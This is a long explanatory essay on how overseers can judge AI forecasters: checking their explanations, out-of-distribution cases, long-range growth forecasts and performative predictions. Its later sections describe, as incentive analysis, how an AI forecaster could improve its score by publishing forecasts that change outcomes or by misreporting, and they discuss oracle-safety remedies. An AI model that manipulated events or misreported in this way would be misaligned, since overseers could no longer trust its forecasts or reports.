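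Information can also affect a forecast without appearing in the explanation. One of the builders interviewed by Dhawka and colleagues had tested a bot on past events and found that a supposedly archived article contained hints from after the forecast date. The model never explicitly used the hints, but the builder believed they had affected its answer. Another builder described a bug that replaced part of the prompt with the wrong text. The models' answers were probably much worse as a result, but nothing was obviously wrong with them. These are two people's impressions, not experiments, but they show why a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the system worked properly.

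Removing a claim and rerunning the forecast also tests the AI's explanation. If the AI attributes its 28% forecast for the merger to the regulator's letter, removing the letter should raise the forecast. If the forecast doesn't change, either another source contains the same news or the letter wasn't the real reason. Checking the facts in an explanation is still worthwhile because a false one may have affected the forecast, but the forecast can be wrong even if they are all true.

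### What to leave to software

Software can do most of the repetitive checking. One builder's bot produced about 10 megabytes of logs for each forecast. If the logs are plain text, that is well over a million words, too much for an overseer to read.

| Check | Work for software | Judgment for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Important claims | Delete claims and rerun the forecast | Whether the change would affect the decision |
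| Sources | Follow links and find repeated quotations | Whether the original source was in a position to know |
| Coherence | Write related questions and do the arithmetic | Whether the questions are related as claimed, and which forecast to doubt |
| Updating | Record every revision and calculate the total | Whether news, noise or a bad starting point explains it |

AI can help with the right-hand column too. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write their related questions, and Paleka and colleagues used a model to reject pairs that weren't logically related. But a model that treats "blocked by March" and "not closed by March" as the same when writing the questions may make the same mistake when checking them, so a person should review a sample of them.

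The software also can't access some sources. The builders described data that a bot couldn't get because it was behind an interactive dashboard or the website restricted access. In the merger example, the quickest way to find out whether three newspapers relied on the same banker may be to phone the reporters. They may refuse to name a source, but one might say whether their newspaper had confirmed the story independently.

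## Recognising a case the track record does not cover

Even a forecaster with an excellent record can face a case that the record does not cover. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast that won't fit in a cinema seat. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula's forecast, however good the formula is.

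The broken leg is easy to confirm and its effect is almost certain, but it is too rare to appear in a formula based on ordinary weeks. Most facts that tempt people to overrule a formula are different. If the professor merely looked tired, the 90% forecast should probably stand, because he must have looked tired on many evenings when he went.

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that people who are free to overrule a formula see too many broken legs. In one study they describe, a rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83% of new cases. Clinicians who saw the rule's answer along with the test results did worse than the rule. Inexperienced clinicians were right in 68% of cases and experienced ones in 75%.

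An AI forecaster can search the news, so it may find out about the leg. An overseer is more likely to have information the AI lacks when that information is unpublished, like the regulator's letter in the merger example. Out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike those on which the forecaster was trained or scored, are harder. The AI may have every available fact, and the overseer may not know whether its forecast is too high or too low, only that its track record is a weaker reason to trust it.

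### When managers overrule a statistical forecast

Many companies let managers change the sales forecasts that their software produces. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, the companies changed 75% of their forecasts, but unusual cases that the software doesn't account for can't be that common.

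At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or, according to *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), often did harm. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. Over a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, as when a manager raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580. If managers had made only their downward changes, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

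Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes did well because people usually make them only when they have good information, since senior managers will notice if a big change goes wrong. Forecasters often seemed to make small changes to show that they were still doing a job. The upward changes suffered from optimism about promotions and price cuts, an optimism that colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

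An overseer who is considering a change to an AI's forecast should check whether there is a good reason for it and whether they want that reason to be true. A donor who hopes to see the end of colds should be most suspicious of reasons to raise the AI's 7% forecast. An overseer shouldn't conclude that doubling a small change would improve it, or that lowering a probability is safer than raising it.

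The retailer's upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Its staff were often estimating how much stock would almost always be enough, rather than how much the shops would probably sell, and calling that a "forecast". An official who raises a 3% flood forecast to 10% "to be safe" makes the same mistake. It is better to leave the forecast at 3% and decide to evacuate at that probability.

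These managers were adjusting forecasts from software that was weaker than an AI forecaster. Some had given the software only six months of data, and it had no information about planned promotions. People would have fewer useful changes to make to forecasts from an AI that used the promotion calendar. The managers also had little chance to learn which of their exceptions were real. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for changes, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

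### Subjects on which good forecasters fail

A good overall score can also hide large errors on one kind of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions to resolve from the institute's 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both did badly on some questions about technology.

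| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |

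Across that olympiad question and three others about AI test scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These four misses are weaker evidence than they seem, since the same surge in AI progress probably caused them all. Forecasters expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, so applying a general rule that technology advances faster than forecasters expect would have made those forecasts worse.

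The tournament also included questions about disasters as far ahead as 2100. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the long-term risks, so the short-term results gave little reason to take one view of those risks more seriously than another. A forecaster's score on questions that resolve within three years may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of its forecasts for the end of the century.

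### Fast growth that may stop

Epidemics, housing bubbles and hyperinflations grow faster and faster until something stops them. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable language models tended to make worse long-range forecasts of such growth. It compared 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured their capability with Epoch AI's index of general ability.

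Each model saw the beginning of a series and gave five figures for a later date. It was supposed to put a 10% chance on the outcome falling below the first figure, then 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for the others. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and *y* is the actual outcome. The second term is 1 if the outcome was at most *z* and 0 if it was higher. For each *z*, the formula gives the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most *z*?", and the integral adds up these scores over every *z*. A lower total means a better forecast.

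The CRPS can expose errors that a single yes-or-no question misses. Suppose a town ends up with 500 measles cases. One forecaster had given equal chances to 500 and 2,000 cases, and another to 500 and 200,000. Both had put the chance of more than 1,000 cases at 50%, so both get a Brier score of 0.25 on that question, but their CRPS values are 375 and 49,875. A hospital that planned for the second forecaster's high figure would prepare for a hundred times as many patients as one that planned for the first's.

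The table gives the correlation between capability and accuracy for long-range forecasts or for several horizons combined. A positive number means that more capable models did better.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Treasuries, populations and other quantities in the game Freeciv | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that an intervention stops | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with the same kind of crash | +0.61 |
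| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| US influenza, recent seasons | +0.14 |

The simulations suggest that a crash alone doesn't cause the problem. When growth was steady, more capable models forecast better even though the series later crashed. Influenza fits this explanation because it grows less explosively than measles. Its small positive correlation could easily be chance, however.

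The measles data are the best real-world evidence. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series knowing that the growth had ended, which makes failure look more common than it would be in practice. For measles, they used all 1,339 pre-vaccine seasons with enough data, counting each state separately. More capable models did better at forecasting two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64 between capability and performance, but worse at 16 weeks, where the correlation was −0.42.

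The error was mostly at the upper end. More capable models detected and extended the accelerating trend, which raised their 90% figure a lot but hardly changed their 10% figure. The higher 90% figure was closer to the truth in severe measles seasons but far too high in ordinary seasons, which are more common. A hospital that is mainly worried about the worst season therefore shouldn't just replace the best model with a weaker one.

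Telling the models what the numbers represented did not reliably help. When they were told which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting, and the start date, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. Similar information about hyperinflations made no difference, although the models correctly identified the crisis 46 times out of 48 when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, correctly warned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle figure was about seven million times too high.

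The researchers also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Both greater size and the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant made forecasts of the simulated crashes worse. This training increased the error at least tenfold on 63% of the crash series for the larger model and 41% for the smaller one.

A good Brier score on yes-or-no questions would not have revealed any of this, because more capable models did better on such questions about the same Freeciv games, with a correlation of +0.45. ForecastBench uses questions of this kind, so an AI's place on its leaderboard is weak evidence about how well it would forecast the size of an epidemic.

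Merrill and colleagues compared the models with each other, not with people, so their results do not show that an overseer would do better. The models in the time-series tests were given only a series of numbers and little or no time to reason. More reasoning may not be enough, since the link between greater capability and worse long-range forecasts was even stronger (a correlation of −0.56) among models that reasoned before forecasting Freeciv games. But a commercial forecaster that looks up how earlier epidemics ended might avoid the mistake. To check, an overseer can ask for low, middle and high figures as well as a single probability, and for the chance that growth will stop before the deadline. If the AI gives a 60% chance that growth will stop but its middle figure assumes that growth continues, the forecast is inconsistent.

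### Storms and records outside the training data

Weather researchers can test how a model handles unfamiliar cases by removing such cases from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on all the data and another without any cyclones of Category 3 or above. Both forecast global weather about equally well, so the second version's average score did not show that it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms.

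A version trained on strong cyclones in other oceans, but none in the ocean where the researchers tested it, still had some skill at forecasting them there. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that the AI model GraphCast forecast Dubai's record rainfall of April 2024 eight days ahead, even though its training data contained nothing close to that much rain in the region. It had apparently learned from similar storms elsewhere. An event without a local precedent may therefore resemble events from other parts of the world in an AI's training data.

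A case can be unfamiliar without being extreme in size. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared the AI model Pangu-Weather with traditional models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics. Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

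In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found that AI models that give probabilities clearly outperformed the main European physics-based system on extreme heat, including records, in every region and at every forecast range they considered. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues had reported earlier, in *Science Advances* (2026), that a leading physics-based model beat AI models on record-breaking weather. On its own, that result would have been a good reason to distrust AI in a record heatwave.

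Wessel and colleagues argue that many earlier studies made AI look worse than it was by comparing single-number forecasts. Suppose, for example, that the record high is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error will forecast the average, 37.8°C, and seem to miss the possible record. A model that gives probabilities can report the 30% chance of breaking it.

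*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI weather models on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational models' advantage over the European system was larger near cyclones than across the globe. But the storm intensities they produced were still close to those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that is widely used to train such models and tends to understate the strongest winds. A town could therefore get a better forecast of a storm's path and still underestimate its peak winds.

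The clearest evidence on what human forecasters add predates these AI models. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak et al., 2014) compared forecasts by staff at a US forecasting centre with the computer forecasts they worked from. The staff improved next-day forecasts of heavy rain by 20–40% over two American models and by 5–15% over a European one. As with the sales managers, large changes to temperature forecasts generally helped. But the staff did not beat the best computer forecasts that combined many runs and corrected for past errors. Their advantage over AI models is probably even smaller.

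### Whether AI progress is an exception

Good forecasters may do badly on the subject of AI itself. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, though he reports that some experts disagree. In early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI appears to have solved one in September.

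One such miss is weak evidence, but there have been others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

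Epoch AI describes a more successful set of forecasts, from a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would do by the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
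| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of the forecasts for test scores were close, but the respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were more inclined than most people to predict fast progress. They came mainly from the audience of AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, and half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030.

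The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd, however, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% at the end of 2026. AI passed that level a year early and had scored 94% by September 2026. So it was possible to forecast AI progress, but someone with relevant knowledge and a fairly optimistic view could still be badly wrong.

Todd gives two reasons for the error. It was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If a score doubles every few months, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. An overseer can look for both mistakes in an AI forecaster's reasoning.

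Raising every forecast of AI progress to make up for this would have improved the revenue forecasts but worsened those for SWE-bench and public concern. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on the economy or jobs by now. The three companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, and Merrill and colleagues found that capable models extend this kind of growth too far, the opposite of Todd's mistake of giving a fast trend too little weight. Explosive growth is therefore a reason to expect a larger error, but an overseer cannot tell from it which way to correct the forecast.

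### Signs to write down before seeing the number

An overseer who sees the forecast first can always find something unusual about the case. It is safer to look for warning signs before seeing the forecast and write down any that apply. The examples in this table are invented, except for colds and measles.

| Sign | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed rules | Whether a law, procedure or technology has changed since the cases in the record | A new law gives regulators twice as long to review mergers |
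| No close precedent | Whether anyone can name similar cases, including in other countries or industries | Two national space agencies plan to merge |
| Horizon beyond any scored one | The longest forecast in the record that has resolved | The record covers months, but the question is about colds in 2040 |
| Explosive growth | Whether the quantity keeps doubling, and what could stop it | Measles cases early in the season |
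| Altered definitions | Whether the source still counts the same thing | A survey of colds switches from symptoms to positive tests |

The note should also give the reason in a sentence. It should be specific enough for a colleague to check, such as "The review period doubled in June, and all but four of the mergers in the record closed before then", rather than "This deal feels different". The overseer can use an AI to search for rule changes and precedents, but should not ask it for a forecast during that search.

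Every case is new in some way, so the list needs testing too. The merger team could apply it to 200 resolved questions, with the forecasts and outcomes hidden. If it flags half of them, it is too broad. If the AI beats the base rate by as much on the flagged questions as on the rest, the list is not picking out cases the record fails to cover. Most flags will be false alarms even with a good list, so a flag should lead to a closer look and not automatically to a changed forecast.

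### When "out of distribution" is an excuse

In 2026 Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. These forecasts were unwelcome because his movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had decided the question was outside the range of things AI forecasters are probably good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look", since he was rejecting the forecasters the first time they really challenged his worldview.

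Alexander was right that no treaty has used this kind of verification and that AI is changing quickly. He also noted that AI experts had outperformed superforecasters at predicting AI progress. But predicting AI progress is a different task from predicting what two rival governments will sign. Such agreements have partial precedents, including the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and an AI forecaster can study how often such talks succeed and how long they take.

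A useful test is whether Alexander would also have dismissed a high forecast, such as 40%, as out of distribution. If not, he was objecting to the number and not to the method. A gap in the track record also doesn't show that the forecast is too low. The true chance could be below 1%, since the event requires both governments to agree to a treaty, a slowdown and a particular form of verification.

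He could also have accepted the 1% forecast and kept supporting the treaty. A campaign that raised the chance to 1.5% might be worth a great deal to someone who thinks unchecked AI could be catastrophic. That argument depends on the campaign's effect and doesn't require the forecast to be wrong.

### Putting a number on the doubt

An overseer who has a specific reason for doubt need not choose between accepting the forecast and throwing it away. Let *w* be the chance that the record does not cover the case. The overall probability is then

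(1 − *w*) × (probability if covered) + *w* × (probability if not covered).

For example, FutureSearch's system added to its colds forecast that halving colds in 14 years would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". The fifty years of failed vaccine work might be a poor guide if AI greatly speeds up medical research. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 20% chance of such a speed-up, and a 30% chance that colds would then halve. If the AI's 7% is right without the speed-up, the overall chance of halving colds is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 30% = 11.6%.

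The 20% and the 30% are the donor's guesses, so it is worth seeing how much they matter.

| Chance the record does not cover the case | Probability if not covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 30% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 30% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 2% | 6.0% |

The doubt matters only if the donor would give a clearly different probability without the record. If that probability is 10%, the result barely changes, and arguing further about whether the record covers the case is a waste of time. If it is 30%, and the donor would fund the project at anything above 10%, the donor needs only to decide whether *w* is more than about 13%.

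The same calculation limits how far a vague doubt can move a forecast. If Alexander had allowed a 20% chance that the treaty question was not covered, raising FutureSearch's 1% to 10% would have required a 46% chance of a treaty if it was not. He would have had to explain why a treaty was then almost as likely as not. With a true broken leg, *w* is close to 100%, and the formula's answer has little effect on the final forecast.

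The donor risks counting the same doubt twice. The AI may already have allowed for faster medical research when it gave 7%, and adjusting for the donor's 20% would then make the forecast too high. The donor can check by asking the AI for two forecasts, one that assumes such a speed-up and one that rules it out. If the second is also about 7%, the original forecast probably left the speed-up out, and the donor's calculation is reasonable. If the second is 3%, the calculation should start from 3%, which gives 8.4%. This check doesn't settle how much weight an overseer's own estimates deserve in general, but writing down the 20% and the 30% at least lets someone check later whether the overseer's exceptions tend to be real.

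## Forecasters with a stake, and forecasts that change the outcome

An AI forecast may deserve caution even when the forecaster has an excellent record on closely similar questions, because publishing the forecast may change the outcome, and someone may profit if people believe it.

### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Suppose, as an illustration, that a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. The likelier a run looks, the more people withdraw. If the published forecast is *p*, the chance of a run is

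0.1 + 0.8*p*.

The chance of a run is 10% if the newspaper prints a forecast of 0%, and 90% if it prints 100%. The only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that matches the chance it produces, is 50%. So the AI can be right only by forecasting a 50% chance of a run, even though the chance would have been 10% if the newspaper had printed 0%.

An AI that starts with a lower forecast and keeps correcting it ends up at the same figure. If it publishes 20%, the chance becomes 26%. If it then publishes 26%, the chance becomes about 31%. Each correction is sensible, but together they raise the bank's risk towards 50%.

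Researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative. Zillow, a property website, publishes house-price predictions that affect what houses sell for, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may avoid it, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives traffic as an example.

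Several different forecasts can also each come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank whose customers respond in an S-shaped way, weakly to changes near 0 or 100% and strongly in between. The chance of a run is then

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The table applies this formula and adds the expected Brier score.

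| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 71.8% | 0.203 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, but the 60% forecast is unstable. If the AI first published 50% and kept correcting itself, its forecast would fall to 10%. If it first published 70%, its forecast would rise to 90%. The first forecast published in the newspaper could therefore determine whether the bank fails, and the AI would look well calibrated either way.

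### When no forecast can be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied in 1954 that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, there is always a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it.

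Policy can produce such jumps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which a government imposes social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 80% then leads to few cases and a forecast of 20% leads to many, so any single probability the forecaster gives will be wrong.

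Choosing forecasts at random can solve this problem. If the AI says 49% half the time and 51% the other half, many cases follow the 49% forecasts and few follow the 51% forecasts, so about half of all its forecasts come true. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find well-calibrated forecasts by randomizing like this, however people react to them. The proof builds on the same work that showed how an ignorant forecaster could stay calibrated.

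Perdomo also shows that these forecasts can be useless. They may explain none of the difference between the cases where the event happens and those where it doesn't, and someone looking at the record might not suspect that the forecasts had any influence. If an AI gave each of a hundred banks like the one in the first example a 50% chance of a run, about fifty would have one. The AI would be perfectly calibrated even though it had caused many of the runs.

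### What the Brier score rewards

The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecaster can't control the part of the score due to chance, and a forecaster that can influence the event also controls that part. The table uses the first bank again, where the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Part due to error | Part due to chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
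| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score of any the AI could publish. Forecasts of 0% and 100% score better because, although slightly wrong, they make the outcome much easier to predict. The score also gives the AI no reason to prefer calming the customers to causing a run. The problem is worse with the S-shaped response, because a forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain.

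Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every rule that, like the Brier score, makes honesty the best policy when forecasts have no influence, a forecaster can sometimes score better by misreporting, even when only one forecast is self-consistent. For yes-or-no questions, some rules keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, but they make the stakes extremely uneven. Such a rule might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest.

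These results are about incentives and don't show that any current AI forecaster manipulates events. A system trained on questions that have already resolved can't improve its score by changing the answers. Oesterheld and colleagues also found that training methods which treat the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast tend to lead to self-consistent forecasts. That removes the reward for lying, but the S-shaped example shows that a self-consistent forecast can still be disastrous. An overseer should ask the vendor whether the system learns from its scores on forecasts that the public has seen.

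### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to keep the forecast private, but a newspaper or a government that owes the public a warning can't do that. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding a few forecasts, chosen at random, and scoring the AI only on those. Readers see the rest, but the AI has no incentive to influence them because those forecasts don't affect its score.

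The drawback is that the AI now predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Suppose the first bank has a 15% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. The AI will forecast 15%, and printing that will raise the chance to 22%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast profits almost perfectly when its forecasts stayed hidden, but a company with a correct hidden forecast of 6 made 7.8 once the forecast was public.

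Hiding forecasts also means the overseer takes longer to learn how accurate the system is. If the overseer hides one forecast in twenty, the system must make 15,600 forecasts to yield the 780 scored ones needed to detect a gap of 0.01 in Brier score. Some of the hidden forecasts may be warnings that people needed. The overseer can't solve this by asking a second AI the same question, because the first system's score would then depend on how people reacted to the second system's forecast.

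For warnings, though, the overseer often wants to know the chance of disaster if nobody reacts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If a regulator sees a forecast of a 40% chance of a bank run and prevents the run by lending the bank money, the forecast may have been excellent. An overseer who records it only as a 40% forecast of something that didn't happen will undervalue the systems that give the most useful warnings.

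Another remedy is to ask for a forecast under each possible action. In the Covid-19 example, the AI can forecast few cases with distancing and many without it, and both predictions stay correct whichever the government chooses. Boeken and colleagues show that this works reliably only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. A published forecast of what will happen if the central bank guarantees deposits could still frighten customers, so the regulator would have to keep it private or include the customers' reaction in the question.

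Even then, ordinary scoring can reward a false forecast for an action nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work, which is retold here with invented projects. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance, and a funder will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the AI reports both chances honestly, the funder chooses A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the AI lowers its forecast for A to 20%, the funder chooses B, and the expected score improves to about 0.19 because B's result is easier to predict. The false forecast for A isn't penalized because A is never funded, so the forecast is never tested.

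The funder could prevent this by sometimes choosing a project at random and giving extra weight to the scores for rarely chosen projects, but it would then sometimes back the worse project. Rewarding the AI for how well the chosen project does encourages it to recommend the right one, but doesn't by itself make its probabilities accurate. The funder could also count only the part of the score due to error, which would favour the honest 50% in the bank example. But estimating that part requires at least two outcomes for each action taken, and in practice many more, from cases similar enough to compare. A funder with hundreds of small grants may have enough similar cases, but a central bank facing one failing bank does not.

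### People who profit when others believe a forecast

Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and does not find it reassuring that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems behind AI forecasts. The clearest recent case of someone profiting from published views involves a human, Andrew Left, who founded Citron Research and was known as a short seller (someone who profits when a share price falls). In June 2026 a jury found him guilty on 13 of 17 counts (Bloomberg Law, *Short Seller Andrew Left Found Guilty of Securities Fraud*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that he used his public platform to move share prices and traded against the positions he presented to investors, earning at least $21 million. Left said the jury had got it wrong and hinted at an appeal.

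Prosecutors said the core of Left's fraud was hiding what he intended to trade, according to the law firm Fenwick, so they did not have to show that his opinions were mistaken. A record of his accuracy would therefore not have settled whether he committed fraud. Disclosing trading plans helps more. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that the firm Muddy Waters now warns readers that it may start closing most of its bet, "possibly all", once it publishes a report.

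Firms that sell AI forecasts may have a similar conflict. Astral Codex Ten reports that FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market and that Preseen claims huge gains on Kalshi. Neither claim is evidence that the company has slanted a forecast. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* tested the company's forecasts on Kalshi using simulated trades.

In one of those forecasts, from February 2026, FutureSearch's system gave a 10% chance that the United States would take control of part of Greenland before 2027, while Kalshi's price implied 41%. A trader could have bet against a takeover for 59 cents. If publishing the forecast had then pushed the implied chance down to 30%, the trader could have sold the bet for 70 cents, a gain of 19%, without waiting for the question to resolve. A trader who had to hold the bet until then would profit only if no takeover happened. An overseer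 should therefore ask what the forecaster owns and when it can sell.

Markets with little money in them are easier to move. On a question about SpaceX launches, the simulated trader found only $60 worth of bets at acceptable prices. The companies that run prediction markets may also have a stake in the prices that AI forecasters read, and regulators are examining these companies' trading arms (Yang, *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms*).

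An operator can mislead people by choosing which forecasts to show, without altering any of them. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest of ten runs will be about 8 points above the average. An operator who wants a merger to look likely could publish 78% instead of 70%, and the system would have produced that number. The overseer can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and asking for the median.

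Some operators may go further and invent results. Masnick, in *prediction markets*, describes a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that influencers working for Polymarket had faked winning bets in their videos. The report is more credible because the Journal's publisher has a deal with Polymarket and so had little to gain from the story.

Advisers may also earn more when clients follow their advice. Suppose an AI's operator earns a fee each time a client goes ahead with a deal, and clients go ahead when the forecast is above 50%. Raising a forecast from 45% to 55% wins the fee and adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score for that question. If the operator does this on one question in ten, the average score gets worse by 0.001, which is too little for anyone to notice.

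Looking for a slant in a particular direction works much better. The overseer can take only the questions on which the operator stood to gain from a high forecast, and compare the average forecast with how often the events happened. A slant of 10 percentage points would usually show up in about 200 independent questions. The overseer has to know the operator's interests to run this test, which is a good reason to insist on their disclosure before buying the forecasts.

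Users may not notice a slant without help. Most of the expert analysts in the Anthropic study mentioned earlier went along with their AI agent's preference, but that study concerned outcome measures, so it is only indirect evidence about slanted probabilities.

### Three questions to ask in order

The table applies three questions to two invented situations.

| Question | Colds forecast sent to one donor | Merger forecast on a popular website |
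|---|---|---|
| Who gains if people believe it? | Perhaps a rival charity | Traders who have bet against the merger |
| Who else sees it? | Nobody | Shareholders, lenders and the regulator |
| Would the number differ if nobody acted on it? | Hardly, because one gift is a small part of the budget | Possibly, because nervous lenders might withdraw |

Overseers should first ask who gains, because the answer may be a reason to get the forecast from someone else. They should consider the operator, its investors and whoever paid for the forecast.

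The size of a forecast's audience affects how strongly the outcome responds to it. If few of the bank's customers read the newspaper, the chance of a run might be only 0.1 + 0.2*p*. The self-consistent forecast is then 12.5%, and forecasting 0% instead improves the AI's expected Brier score by less than 0.01. A popular AI forecaster could have more influence than any single human expert, because thousands of people may act on the same forecast at once.

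For the last question, the overseer can ask the AI for two forecasts, one assuming nobody else will see it and one assuming it will be headline news. If both are about 15%, influence can probably be ignored. If they are 15% and 50%, the decision whether to publish partly determines whether there will be a run. The second forecast depends on predicting how people will react, and language models have been better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size, so the gap between the forecasts can warn of influence but doesn't measure it precisely.

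### Whether an AI is easier to audit than an expert

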